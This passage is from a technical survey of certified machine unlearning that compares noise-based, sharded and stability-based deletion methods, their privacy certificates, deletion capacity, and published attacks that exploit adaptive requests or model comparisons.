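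The noise levels that Koloskova and colleagues report for their gradient-clipping runs are too low for ε = 1. In six of the ten MNIST settings, C₀ is 0.01 and the network takes one noisy step with η = 0.0001 and C₁ = 100. The starting points can be 0.02 apart and the two gradient steps can add another 0.02, so the noise has to mask a gap of 0.04. The reported noise has a standard deviation of 0.028 per weight, which gives ε of about 6.6 at δ = 0.00001 under the exact Gaussian condition. Reaching ε = 1 would take a standard deviation of about 0.15. The CIFAR-10 settings follow the same rule, which appears to limit the Rényi divergence of order 1 to ε without converting to (ε, δ).

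The paper's comparison used the full noise required for output perturbation, 0.097 for a gap of 0.02, and so favoured the paper's own method. The experiments also included a version of that method labelled ε = 0.1, which was clearly less accurate. By the same calculation, that version's true ε was about 1.8, so meeting ε = 1 would require more noise than the least accurate run shown.

### Whether the old model helps at all

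Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, argue that noisy fine-tuning with a certificate of this kind cannot both reach good accuracy and be faster than retraining. The certificate's proof covers any two starting points within the clipping radius, including random weights. If noisy fine-tuning from the trained network almost always reaches 90% accuracy within T steps, the certificate implies that it almost always does so from random weights too. That would retrain the network in T steps, so T cannot be smaller than the fastest retraining time.

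The argument resembles Gunn's proof that a removal method certified for every training algorithm gains nothing from the trained model. Dolgova and Stich describe the argument's limits. It assumes that the number of steps does not depend on the model's weights, and that retraining takes about as long to reach a slightly less reliable result as to reach the original one. It also weakens as ε grows, because the two failure rates may differ by a factor of e^ε.

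Koloskova and colleagues attribute their networks' fast recovery to useful information that survives the noise, but their settings make that doubtful. In the one-step MNIST runs, they shrink the network's weight vector to a norm of 0.01 and then add noise with a norm about 180 times as large. The result is close to a fresh random initialization, so the savings over retraining may come more from the scale of that initialization and the settings they chose for each budget than from anything the old model had learned.

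### One block of weights at a time

Noise does more damage in larger networks because the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. Dolgova and Stich ran noisy fine-tuning on ViT-Tiny, an image transformer with between five and six million weights. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20%, and 300 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it. Dolgova and Stich also show that adding more noisy steps would not solve this, because the proof by Koloskova and colleagues requires a minimum amount of noise per step regardless of the number of steps. A different proof might require less.

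Their remedy is to divide the space of weights into k orthogonal blocks. They run noisy fine-tuning on one block at a time while the others stay frozen, then finish with ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network. If the blocks are random and of equal size, each holds roughly 1/√k of the gap and receives 1/k of the permitted Rényi divergence. The required noise depends on the squared gap divided by the divergence, so the noise per weight stays the same. But each step disturbs only 1/k of the weights, so the noise vector is shorter by a factor of √k, or about a third as long with ten blocks. Every weight still receives noise eventually, but the active block can adjust before noise is added to the next one. The schedule takes k times as many noisy steps, and random blocks need memory that grows with the square of a layer's size.

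Dolgova and Stich also replace the clipping radius. The worst case allows the starting points to be 2C₀ apart, but networks trained on D and on R from the same random initialization usually end up much closer. Dolgova and Stich set the noise to hide only Δ(ρ), the distance that the two networks stay within except with probability ρ. The certificate then concerns the models that training actually produces, so the argument about random weights no longer applies.

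The certificate requires knowing Δ(ρ), and no general formula gives it for deep networks. Dolgova and Stich estimate it by training ten pairs of networks with the same starting weights and data order, with and without a random 10% of the data, and taking a cautious value from the ten distances. Ten pairs cannot support a guarantee at δ = 0.00001. Even if all ten distances fall below the chosen value, the data are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with one pair in four exceeding it. The estimate also covers only deletions like those in the trial runs, so deleting a whole class needs a new one. If a later estimate is larger, the developer can recalculate ε for a finished deletion without repeating it. Dolgova and Stich state that the certificate holds only if Δ(ρ) is known.

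The experiments compared the block method with plain noisy fine-tuning, both using the estimated distance, at δ = 0.00001 and several values of ε. They covered a network with 4.36 million weights on MNIST, and ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-10. When a random 10% of the data was deleted, the block method lost less accuracy and recovered better, with similar results for two, four and ten blocks. At the tightest settings on MNIST, plain noisy fine-tuning never recovered.

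Deleting one class of CIFAR-10 took 0.85 minutes, while retraining took 46. Accuracy was 83.4% on test images, compared with 86.1% for the retrained network, and 96.2% on the retained training images, compared with 100%. Several uncertified methods scored higher on both accuracy measures.

### The largest certified networks

The table lists the networks in these experiments, with the ε and δ that each group states.

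| Work | Weights that the deletion changes | Data | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, public features | linear classifier | LSUN, SST | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Guo and colleagues, private features | linear layer on a small private network | SVHN | about 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Koloskova and colleagues | 4,000 and 20,000 | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.00001 |
| Koloskova and colleagues, frozen ResNet-18 | roughly 18,000 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 1 | 0.00001 |
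| Zhang and colleagues | up to about 11 million | MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN | 100 to 5,000 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Dolgova and Stich | 4.36 million to about 11 million | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | several | 0.00001 |

The largest networks with any reported certificate for all their weights therefore have about 11 million parameters. Mu and Klabjan also reached that size with Rewind-to-Delete, but they added far too little noise for a meaningful ε. Of the three groups at this scale, only Dolgova and Stich achieve both a small δ and useful accuracy, and their guarantee depends on the estimated distance. Certificates that have a small ε and rest on proof alone cover linear models, very small networks, and systems in which private data never influenced most of the weights.

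As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a certified deletion method that covers all of a language model's weights. The RoBERTa system of Guo and colleagues contains a language model, but a deletion changes only the classifier on top of it.

Private training also gives certified removal, without any update to the model. But its guarantee covers one training record, which for a language model may be a short stretch of text. If a person's writing fills a hundred records, even a guarantee of ε = 0.1 per record weakens to ε = 10 for all of them together.

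## Partial retraining and long sequences of requests

Noisy fine-tuning starts from a trained model and tries to hide the influence of the deleted records. A developer who expects deletion requests can instead arrange the training so that each record affects only part of the computation, and redo only that part when a record is deleted. These methods aim at exact deletion, so they need no ε.

### Clustering with few reruns

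Ginart and colleagues built two such methods for k-means clustering, which sorts records into k groups. The standard algorithm picks k starting centres, assigns each record to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. Deleting a record slightly shifts one average, which can change the next round of assignments, and after ten rounds the whole clustering may differ.

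Their first method, quantized k-means, rounds each centre (the average of the records in its cluster) to the nearest point of a randomly placed grid before the next iteration. It saves the unrounded averages and the grid positions. To delete a record, the developer removes it from the saved averages and checks whether any of them now rounds to a different grid point. If none does, training without the record would have given the same clustering, and only the saved averages need updating. If one does, or if the record was a starting centre, the developer retrains without it.

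In a group of 10,000 records with features between 0 and 1, removing one record moves the group's average by at most about 0.0001 in each feature. If the grid spacing is 0.05, the probability that this changes a feature's rounded value is at most 0.2% in each round. With two features and ten rounds, at most about 4% of deletions need a rerun. With 784 features, the same calculation gives a bound above 100%, which doesn't guarantee any saving in computation.

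The second method, divide-and-conquer k-means, splits the records at random into small sets, clusters each set separately, and then clusters the resulting centres. Deleting a record requires reclustering only that record's set and the centres. With a million records in a thousand sets and k = 10, the developer reclusters about 1,000 records and 10,000 centres instead of a million records.

Ginart and colleagues simulated 1,000 deletions on six datasets and measured the average time per request, including the initial training. The table gives the speed-up over rerunning standard k-means after every request.

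| Dataset | Records | Features | Quantized | Divide-and-conquer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celltype | 12,009 | 10 | 163 | 16 |
| Covtype | 15,120 | 52 | 13 | 13 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 | 2.2 | 25 |
| Postures | 74,975 | 15 | 64 | 23 |
| Gaussian (synthetic) | 100,000 | 25 | 526 | 34 |
| Botnet | 1,018,298 | 115 | 584 | 71 |

Their headline speed-up of more than 100 times is an average over the two methods. Quantized k-means averaged 226 times and the divide-and-conquer version 30. The benchmark spreads the first training over 1,000 requests, so neither speed-up could have gone much above 1,000. The clusterings were somewhat worse, with the total squared distance from records to their centres rising by 1% to 16% for the quantized method and by 0.3% to 44% for the other.

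### Shards and slices

SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training extends the divide-and-conquer idea to any learning algorithm. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) split the n training records into S shards and train a model on each in isolation. The models vote to classify a new case. A deletion request requires retraining one model on about n/S records.

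With 100,000 records in 20 shards, 100 requests handled one at a time mean retraining on about 500,000 records in total, against almost ten million for full retraining each time. That is the full factor of 20. If the developer collects m requests and handles them together, the expected number of records to retrain on is

n(1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵐ) − m,

because a shard escapes only if none of the m records is in it. Eight requests already affect about a third of the data, and 60 affect 95%. This is why Bourtoule and colleagues find that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than three requests per shard.

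The developer can also divide the records within a shard into R slices. Training starts on the first slice, continues on the first two together, then on the first three, and so on, and the developer saves the weights before adding each slice. If the deleted record is in slice 7, training resumes from the weights saved just before slice 7 was added. The last stages use the most data and almost always have to run again, so a single deletion takes on average 2/3 + 1/(3R) of the computation of a full run. Slicing therefore makes a single deletion at most 1.5 times faster on average, however many slices there are.

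The main experiments used 20 shards and 50 slices. Purchase is a set of shopping records, and ImageNet is a set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Data | Requests | Share of data to retrain on, from the formula | Speed-up from sharding alone | Reported speed-up with slices | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 8 | 34% | 3.0 | 4.63 | under 2 points |
| SVHN | 18 | 60% | 1.7 | 2.45 | under 2 points |
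| ImageNet | 39 | 86% | 1.2 | 1.36 | 19.45 points (top five guesses) |

With ImageNet split into 20 shards, each model sees only about 64 images per class, and combining the models' votes does not make up for that. Starting from weights pretrained on public images helps. With pretraining, splitting CIFAR-100 into ten shards reduced accuracy by about 4 points, and top-five accuracy by less than 1. SISA loses accuracy even if no one requests deletion, because exact unlearning here means matching a fresh run of SISA.

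Exactness also depends on how the developer assigns records to shards. Each record should go to a shard by its own random draw. If all shards start with exactly 5,000 records, as the analysis by Bourtoule and colleagues assumes, a shard left with 4,997 reveals that three of its records were deleted. A fresh partition of the remaining records would not reveal this.

### Training that rarely needs repeating

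*Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (Ullah, Mai and colleagues, 2021) generalizes the check in quantized k-means. Suppose that training on D gives model a with probability 0.6 and model b with probability 0.4, while training on R would give each with probability 0.5. If the current model is b, the developer keeps it. If it is a, the developer keeps it with probability 5/6 and otherwise switches to b. The final model is then a with probability 0.5, as it would be after retraining, and the model changes only 10% of the time. This equals the statistical distance between the two distributions, and no exact procedure can change the model less often.

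The developer has to switch to b. Retraining from scratch instead would make the final model a with probability 0.55. Similarly, quantized k-means should reuse the saved grid positions when it runs again, because drawing new ones would bias the result toward positions that pass the check.

An algorithm is ρ-TV-stable if changing one record moves its output distribution by a statistical distance of at most ρ. (TV stands for total variation, another name for that distance.) In principle such an algorithm needs new computation for only a fraction ρ of requests. Ullah and colleagues put this into practice with noisy stochastic gradient descent. Training saves every batch and every intermediate set of weights, and deletion works like this:

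1. Find the steps whose batches contained the deleted record, and put another random record in its place. This slightly shifts the centre of the bell curve from which the step drew its weights.
2. At each of these steps, keep the saved weights with a probability equal to the new density at that point divided by the old one, or always if the ratio is above 1.
3. If every step passes, leave the model as it is.
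4. If one fails, reflect that step's weights through the midpoint between the two centres, which supplies the missing probability, and continue training on R from there.

If a model is trained on a million records for 1,000 steps with batches of 1,000, the record appears in about one batch. The check takes a few gradient computations, while training takes a million.

Making training more stable, which means using a smaller ρ, lowers accuracy. For a convex loss and ignoring constants, the excess loss is at most the smaller of 1/√(ρn) and (√d/(ρn))^(4/5). With n = 1 million records and d = 100 weights, this bound is about 0.004 at ρ = 0.01 and 0.0001 at ρ = 1. Ullah and colleagues also prove that no ρ-TV-stable algorithm can always do better than about 1/(ρn). *From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning* (Ullah and Arora, 2023), a follow-up, improves the accuracy guarantee. For neural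 networks, deletion is still exact but the accuracy guarantee no longer applies. After a deletion, the saved batches and weights also have the distribution that retraining would give, so they don't need to be kept secret.

### Requests that depend on the published model

The guarantees for clustering, SISA and stable training assume that people choose their requests without looking at the model. In the earlier example with models a and b, suppose that Alice asks for deletion only if the company publishes model a, because that model is bad for her. If she asks, the current model must be a, and it remains a after the deletion with probability 5/6. Retraining would produce model a with probability 1/2, so the procedure is not exact for her request, although it is exact for requests fixed in advance.

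This can easily happen. In *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, Gupta, Jung and colleagues give the example of security researchers who publish an attack that identifies some of the people in the training data, after which those people ask for deletion. They also show with a toy dataset how badly SISA can fail:

1. The training set contains every record twice, and SISA deals the records out at random into three shards.
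2. Each shard's model is a lookup table, which gives the right label for records it contains and a blank for all others.
3. The majority vote is right only if a record's two copies are in different shards, which happens two times in three.
4. Someone who sees only the predicted labels requests the deletion of every record that the vote gets right.
5. Both copies of each remaining record are in one shard, so the vote gets every one of them wrong.

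Retraining would draw a new partition, and the resulting model would get about two thirds of the remaining records right. If 100 different records remain, that model would get all of them wrong with a probability of about 2 in 10⁴⁸, whereas the model left by SISA's deletion is certain to get them all wrong. No practically useful ε allows so large a difference.

Gupta and colleagues tried a similar attack on real networks, with two and six shards, on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. This time the attacker could see every shard's model. Networks tend to be overconfident about records they trained on, so the attacker guessed that each record belonged to the shard whose model was most confident of its correct label, then deleted the records that seemed to belong to the first half of the shards. If the system were retrained from scratch, that half's models would,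 by symmetry, be less accurate than the other half's 50% of the time. After SISA's deletions, the frequency differed significantly from 50% on all three datasets.

Their repair applies differential privacy to the random numbers used in training, such as those that assign data to shards. If published predictions reveal little about those numbers, a requester's choice of deletions can't depend strongly on them. The developer adds noise to the vote among the models trained on the shards, and retrains everything once the predictions have used up the privacy allowance.

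The theorem is hard to use. Let ε₀ be the privacy level of the random numbers and k the number of shards. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the deletion guarantee has ε ≈ ε₀²k and δ ≈ e^(−ε₀²k/2). Reducing δ to 0.01 requires ε₀²k = 9.2, and an ε of 9.2 guarantees almost nothing. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the constants will rarely give useful parameters in practice. When they tested the attack against models trained with modest gradient noise, far less than the theorem requires, the frequency returned to a level they could not distinguish from 50%, with a modest loss of accuracy. This is evidence only that the noise protects against this particular attack.

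Methods that draw all their random numbers after the request don't need this repair, because nobody can see those numbers before choosing what to delete. Gupta and colleagues give as examples the version of Descent-to-Delete with fresh noise, the method of Sekhari and colleagues, and the Newton mechanism of Guo and colleagues. Including the Newton mechanism seems to be a mistake, because it draws its random vector b in training and keeps it through later removals. Someone who knows the training data can calculate b from the first model, then request the deletion of record 1 if b's first entry is positive and of record 2 if it is negative. After a request for record 1, an observer who repeats the calculation on the updated model almost always finds a positive first entry, whereas after retraining it would be positive half the time.

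### When exact retraining reveals a record

In *Forget Unlearning*, Chourasia and Shah argue that matching retraining is not enough when requests are adaptive. In their simplest example, a company publishes the sum of its records, each of which is −2, −1, 1 or 2. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion; otherwise, everyone with a positive number does.

- With records −2, −1 and 2, the sum is −1. The two negative records go, and the new sum is 2.
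- With records −2, 1 and 2, the sum is 1. The two positive records go, and the new sum is −2.

Someone who sees only the second sum and knows how people react can tell whether one of the deleted records was −1 or 1, even though the company recomputed the sum exactly in both cases. In practice, many members of a small group might request deletion after researchers identify one of them in the data. The group's absence from the next model would then suggest that this person belonged to it.

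The formal proof uses a published median instead. Other users replace their records with copies of the median, so the median usually stays the same after the owner of the original record deletes it. If the owner deletes it at the tenth request, an observer can read the deleted record from the next release with more than 99% probability.

Their other objection concerns secret states and applies even to requests fixed in advance. Suppose a server secretly keeps one bit about a deleted person, and every later release contains a random bit that matches it 54% of the time. After retraining, the released bit would be equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each release satisfies ε = 0.1. After 1,000 releases, the majority value of the released bits matches the secret bit more than 99% of the time. The saved model in Descent-to-Delete is a milder case, since each later deletion shrinks the trace of earlier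 ones.

Chourasia and Shah rule out secret states, as described earlier, and require privacy for the people who remain. Suppose a method meets their deletion guarantee at ε₁ for requests fixed in advance, and every model is also ε₂-private for the records still in the data (both measured by Rényi divergence). The method then meets the guarantee at ε₁ + pε₂ when the requester has seen p earlier models. Chourasia and Shah also prove that some privacy for the remaining records is necessary. The sum in their example gives those records no privacy, so one record's value could affect the choice of the others through people's reactions.

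The algorithm continues gradient descent from the last published model, adding noise at every step. In the thousand-record example with λ = 0.1, making ε₁ ten times smaller than ε₂ takes 33 steps per deletion, and the theorem's accuracy condition raises that to 41. Retraining would take 36 steps (for 100 weights and ε₂ = 0.1 at order 20), so the algorithm saves no steps at that size. With a million records, retraining would take 229 steps. The weak point is the term pε₂, which grows with the number of published models p and reaches 10 after 100 models at ε₂ = 0.1.

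### Comparing the models before and after

Chourasia and Shah consider only what an observer learns from models published after the deletion. In their view, the right to be forgotten doesn't cover what a company published before the request. But anyone who kept the earlier model, or stored its answers, can still compare them with the later models.

*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports how much an attacker can learn by comparing a model before and after a deletion. The attacker sends the same record to the old and new models and collects the class probabilities each one returns. A second classifier then predicts whether the company deleted that record. To train this classifier, the attacker builds imitation models on separate data, deletes records from them, and measures how their outputs change. The attack works even when the company deletes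 the record correctly, by retraining from scratch.

The attack that compares the models from before and after a deletion works best where ordinary attacks fail. On a decision tree that hardly overfits, the usual test of whether a record was in the training data had an AUC close to 0.5, about the same as guessing. Comparing the two models gave an AUC of 0.89, so the deletion request exposed a person whom the original model had protected fairly well.

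Three defences stopped the attack: publishing only the predicted label, smoothing the probabilities (temperature scaling), and training with differential privacy. Publishing only the highest class probability did not stop it. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes a later attack that needs only the labels, so publishing only the predicted label is now a weaker defence.

Whether a mechanism prevents the leak depends on when it adds noise. In the Newton mechanism of Guo and colleagues, the noise b is the same before and after a removal, so it cancels however large it is, and the two published models differ by exactly the step H⁻¹Δ. Someone who knows the remaining records can calculate H, recover Δ, subtract λw*, and get a multiple of the deleted person's features.

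Noise drawn afresh at each deletion does not cancel, but it must be large enough to hide the record's whole effect, not just the error the deletion leaves. Descent-to-Delete with ten steps per deletion adds far too little noise for that, as described earlier. Suppose the first model is (ε₁, δ₁)-differentially private, and the deletion adds fresh noise and is (ε₂, δ₂)-indistinguishable from retraining, whatever the first model is. By the composition rule for differential privacy, a deleted record is then (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-indistinguishable from one that was never there, even to someone who sees both models. Private retraining with fresh noise has ε₂ = 0. The method of Ullah and colleagues usually leaves the published model unchanged, so after most requests there is nothing to compare.

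### Certifying every published model together

The removal budget of the Newton mechanism and the steady error of Descent-to-Delete keep each model in a long series close to its retrained counterpart, but an observer who sees all the models may still be able to distinguish the series from retraining. For example, if distinguishing each of 100 models from its retrained counterpart is as hard as distinguishing N(0, 1) from N(1, 1), distinguishing the whole series may be as easy as distinguishing N(0, 1) from N(10, 1).

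Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning*, certify the whole series of published models, using the Gaussian criterion of Pandey and colleagues. They compare it with the series that exact retraining would publish under the same noise rule. Requests may depend on everything published so far, as long as the requester follows the same policy in both cases.

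For each release, the developer takes one Newton step from the original model to account for all the records deleted so far, and retrains once the number of deletions would exceed a cap of M. After m deletions, the bound on the step's error grows roughly as m²/n². If the noise is independent at every release, it has to hide each of these errors separately. Kuang and Xia instead keep the previous release's noise and add a little more, so the noise follows a random walk. The observer already has the previous model, so the new noise only has to hide the change in the error since that release, which grows roughly as m/n².

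If the bound for one deletion is the unit, the m-th error is m² and the m-th change is 2m − 1. For 100 single deletions, independent noise needs a variance proportional to 1⁴ + 2⁴ + … + 100⁴, about 2.05 billion, while the random walk needs (1 + 3 + … + 199)², which is 100 million. The standard deviation per weight is therefore about 4.5 times as large with independent noise. A single release after all 100 deletions would also need 100 million, so releasing the 99 intermediate models with the random walk requires no extra noise in the worst case.

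Kuang and Xia confirmed the ordering in simulations with both fixed and adaptive requests, and on 24,000 credit-card records with 16 deletions. When they let the cap grow almost in proportion to the data size n (0.05·n^0.9), the errors rose with n under independent noise and fell under the random walk. The models were tiny, with four weights in the simulations and six for the credit data. The theory assumes a smooth convex loss and a fixed number of weights, and its bounds, like those of Pandey and colleagues, hold only with high probability over random data.

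The certificate also doesn't protect against someone comparing the models before and after a deletion. Both the real series and the reference series start from the original model, without noise. Ignoring constants, one record moves the model by about 1/n, while the first noise added is about M/n², which is 1,500 times smaller for the credit data. Anyone who has the original model and the first update can therefore see the deleted record's effect almost as clearly as if the company had retrained and published the result without noise.

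## What a guarantee costs in noise, accuracy and memory

A company that promises certified deletion needs to know how many people can leave before its model becomes too inaccurate to use. Sekhari and colleagues call this number the deletion capacity. For a learning algorithm A and a removal mechanism M that meet their (ε, δ) definition, it is the largest m for which

E[ max F(M(A(D), U, T(D))) ] − F* ≤ 0.01

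where the maximum runs over all forget sets U of at most m records. F(w) is the average loss of model w on new records from the population that D came from, F* is the lowest loss any model can reach, and T(D) is a small summary of the data that the developer saves during training. The limit of 0.01 is arbitrary. Because the maximum sits inside the average, the people who leave may be the ones whose absence does the most harm.

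By this measure, even exact deletion has a limited capacity. Suppose the records are tosses of a fair coin, 0 or 1, the model is their average, and the loss is the squared distance from a new toss. Removing the deleted tosses from a saved average gives the same result as retraining. But if every deleted toss is a 1, the average of a thousand tosses falls from 0.5 to 0.4 after 167 deletions, and the loss on new tosses rises by 0.01. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some losses, at ε = 1, no mechanism can delete more than a fixed fraction of the data, even with full access to R.

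### One correction and some noise

Their mechanism takes the same Newton step as that of Guo and colleagues, but it adds the noise after the step and does not need the dataset:

1. In training, find the minimiser w* over D and save it together with the average Hessian of the n records.
2. When people ask for deletion, they hand in their own records. Subtract those records' part of the Hessian to get H, the average Hessian over R.
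3. Compute w* + H⁻¹g/(n − m), where g is the sum of the deleted records' gradients at w*.
4. Publish the result with normal noise of standard deviation σ = (r/ε)·√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) on each weight.

The number r limits how far step 3 can land from the minimiser over R. If every record's loss curves upwards by at least λ, no gradient is longer than C, and no record's Hessian changes by more than κ per unit of distance, then

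r = 2κC²m²/(λ³n²).

The alternative is to train privately and ignore requests. The noise must then hide the full effect of m records, which grows with m/n, while r grows with (m/n)². The length of the noise vector grows with √d in both cases. Keeping the loss within its limit therefore allows m to grow as n/√d for private training and as n/d^(1/4) for the correction. The capacities that Sekhari and colleagues prove, leaving out constants and some logarithms, are

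nε/√(d·log(e^ε/δ)) for private training, and

n√ε/(d·log(1/δ))^(1/4) for the correction.

The table shows how many deletions each method can cover at ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001 before the noise alone could raise the loss by 0.01. It uses the earlier logistic regression, with λ = 0.1, C = 1, a curvature of at most 0.35 and κ = 0.1, on a million records.

| Weights d | Private training, no update | One correction | Ratio |
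|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 275 | 5,246 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 27 | 1,659 | 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 524 | 191 |

Losing m records also makes the model worse. Sekhari and colleagues bound this effect by 4mC²/(λn), up to a constant. The bound reaches 0.01 at only 250 deletions, so at 100 weights their proof shows no advantage for the correction. *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2024) later proved a bound that grows with (m/n)² and stays below 0.006 in every row of the table.

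The saved Hessian has d² entries. In double precision, it takes 0.8 gigabytes at 10,000 weights, a hundredth of what the million records would take, but 8 terabytes at a million weights. Sekhari and colleagues also point out that when m is large, retraining by stochastic gradient descent takes less computation than their update, so the main benefit for large requests is that the company can delete the dataset.

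Their lower bound for private training left a gap, since it showed only that a developer cannot delete even one record when n is below about √d/ε. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, closed the gap. With α as the permitted rise in the loss, the capacity of methods based on private training is, up to constants,

nεα/√(d·log(1/δ)) for convex losses, and

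nε√α/√(d·log(1/δ)) for strongly convex ones.

Therefore, no private algorithm can improve on the √d factor in general. Tightening α from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces capacity by a factor of 100 for convex losses and by a factor of 10 for strongly convex ones.

### Paying for dimension in computing time

Sekhari and colleagues did not know whether the d^(1/4) factor was necessary. Allouah and colleagues show that it is unnecessary if the developer still has R. They first fix the noise, with variance α/(2Λd) on each weight, where Λ is the largest curvature of the loss. This noise raises the loss by at most α/4 for any d. They then run gradient descent on R until the model is close enough to the minimiser for the noise to hide the remaining distance.

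With more weights, each one gets less noise, so the descent has to get closer to the minimum. This takes few extra steps, because each step shrinks the remaining distance by a constant factor. In the example above, deleting 5,000 records at α = 0.01 takes about 12 steps with 10,000 weights and 16 with a million. For strongly convex losses with bounded gradients, the capacity becomes n√α, up to constants, and a lower bound from robust statistics shows that no method can do better.

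This result and the one for the correction rely on different resources. Retraining also has a capacity that does not depend on d, so Allouah and colleagues' contribution is speed. They therefore define a second capacity, the number of records that a developer can delete within a given computing time. Their mechanism reads all of R at every step, and their result does not settle whether a mechanism with a small saved summary can also avoid the dependence on d.

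The result also assumes that the deleted records come from the same population as the rest. Suppose the model is the average of 1,000 records, of which 999 lie near 0 and one equals a million. The trained average is about 1,000, so deleting the outlier by descent starts about 1,000 away from the answer, while retraining from zero starts close to it. Allouah and colleagues prove that without a limit on the gradients, a single record can put the starting point any distance away, so deletion can take longer than retraining. Logistic regression with bounded features avoids this problem, but ordinary linear regression does not.

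Their remedy is to trim gradients during training. At each step, and for each weight separately, the developer drops the f largest and f smallest of the records' gradients and averages the rest, where f is the number of deletions to prepare for. Outliers then have little influence on the trained model, and deletion time depends on how well a model can fit R, however unusual the deleted records were. In a regression on 1,000 synthetic records, deletion after ordinary training could take ten times as long as after trimmed training. Trimming also guards against the attack of Marchant and colleagues, in which users plant unusual records to force slow deletions. The developer must choose f before any deletion request arrives, and f cannot exceed a third of the data.

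### Noise that suits the remaining data

Differential privacy must hide a record whatever the other records are, so its noise must be large enough for the worst possible dataset. A private algorithm cannot simply use less noise on well-behaved data, because the noise level would then reveal something about the data. Certified removal can use less noise on such data, as with the Newton steps described earlier, because unlearning and retraining both end with the same retained data R.

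*Less Noise, Same Certificate* turns this into a definition. The retain sensitivity of a calculation f at R is

RS(R) = max ‖f(R ∪ Z) − f(R)‖

where Z may be any set of at most m records. Global sensitivity, which differential privacy uses, takes the maximum over every R as well.

Suppose, for example, that 1,001 people have incomes of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 1,000, in thousands of pounds. The median is 500. Adding any two people moves it to 499 at the lowest or 501 at the highest, so the retain sensitivity for two deletions is 1. In the worst dataset, 501 people have no income and 500 have an income of 1,000. Adding two more people with an income of 1,000 then moves the median from 0 to 1,000, so the global sensitivity is 1,000. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the classical Gaussian formula gives noise with a standard deviation of 4,340 for differential privacy and 4.3 for certified removal. The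 noise for certified removal hardly affects the original median of 500, but the noise for differential privacy is far larger than the median itself.

The set Z must contain all possible records, not only those in D. If the developer calculated the noise level from deletions in D alone, the level would depend on U. A retraining run that never saw U would use a different level, and an observer could tell the two runs apart.

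For models that minimise a strongly convex loss, worst-case bounds use only the curvature λ that the penalty guarantees, but the retained records R usually add more, which reduces the noise needed. If λ_R is the smallest curvature of the loss on R, using it in place of λ divides the noise for an unchanged model by λ_R/λ, and the noise for the correction of Sekhari and colleagues by (λ_R/λ)³. With a penalty of 0.01 and retained data that add at least 0.04 in every direction, these factors are at least 5 and 125.

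Fitting the noise to R matters most when λ is small, which is often where a model predicts best. In tests of logistic regression on MNIST digits compressed to between 15 and 50 features, worst-case noise made predictions nearly random at small λ, while noise fitted to R came close to the accuracy of retraining. Without such compression, the reduction in noise can vanish, because when there are fewer records than weights, only the penalty gives the loss curvature in some directions. The reduction also varied between datasets in a test that computed the total length of the shortest network connecting a set of points. Retain sensitivity was almost as large as global sensitivity for a Bitcoin network and orders of magnitude smaller for a migration network.

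A company that already trains with differential privacy can claim a stronger deletion guarantee without changing its model. If retain sensitivity is a tenth of global sensitivity, a model that is private at ε = 1 covers ten deletions at about ε = 1, rather than the ε = 10 given by the usual group-privacy rule. But the developer needs R to calculate the noise, and *Less Noise, Same Certificate* leaves open how to do this efficiently. The smaller noise that retain sensitivity allows also gives little protection to people whose data remains in the training set.

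### Noise that suits the deleted person

Most records barely affect a model, yet a worst-case certificate uses as much noise for them as for the most influential one. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) sets the noise separately for each request. During training by gradient descent, the developer keeps one number N for each record and updates it at every step:

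N ← cN + η‖∇ℓᵢ(w)‖

where η is the step size and c ≤ 1 is the factor by which a step shrinks the gap between two runs. The result limits how far record i can have moved the model by the end of training. To delete the record, the developer takes K noisy gradient steps on R, with noise in proportion to c^K·N. Two records whose gradients differ by a factor of ten throughout training get noise that differs by the same factor.

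The experiment used ridge regression, which is linear regression with a squared penalty, to estimate the depth of points in photographs of indoor scenes. It had 38,400 training records, and a network with fixed weights supplied the 1,536 features. Training was noisy in this case, so the limits on each record's influence hold only with high probability. At ε = 1, the median record needed an eleventh of the noise that would certify every record, and 98.9% of records needed less than half.

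| Method at ε = 0.1 | Test error (metres) |
|---|---|
| Noise set for each record, five sample records | 0.8 to 3.0 |
| One noise level for all records, same analysis | 4.5 |
| Noisy fine-tuning of Chien and colleagues | 5.4 |
| Private training | 3.7 to 3.9 |

The experiment also exposed a weakness in Guo and colleagues' mechanism, whose proof assumes that training reached the exact minimiser. After 1,000 training steps, the remaining gradient made the mechanism's ε about 4,000. The mechanism became competitive only after 5,000 steps.

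The certificate compares two runs that both use the noise level chosen for record i, so it does not cover what the level itself reveals. An observer who knows R can retrain on it, subtract the result from the published weights, and estimate the noise level from the difference. With about 1,500 weights, the estimate is accurate to within roughly 2%. The level indicates how much influence the deleted person had, so the observer can tell an outlier from a typical record, but cannot read off the person's data. Under the definition of Sekhari and colleagues, which uses the same noise for an empty request, the method would not meet its stated ε. The main analysis sets this disclosure aside, and an appendix estimates its effect. The certificate also does not cover sequences of requests, or an observer who compares the deletion of one person with the deletion of another.

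### What the developer has to store

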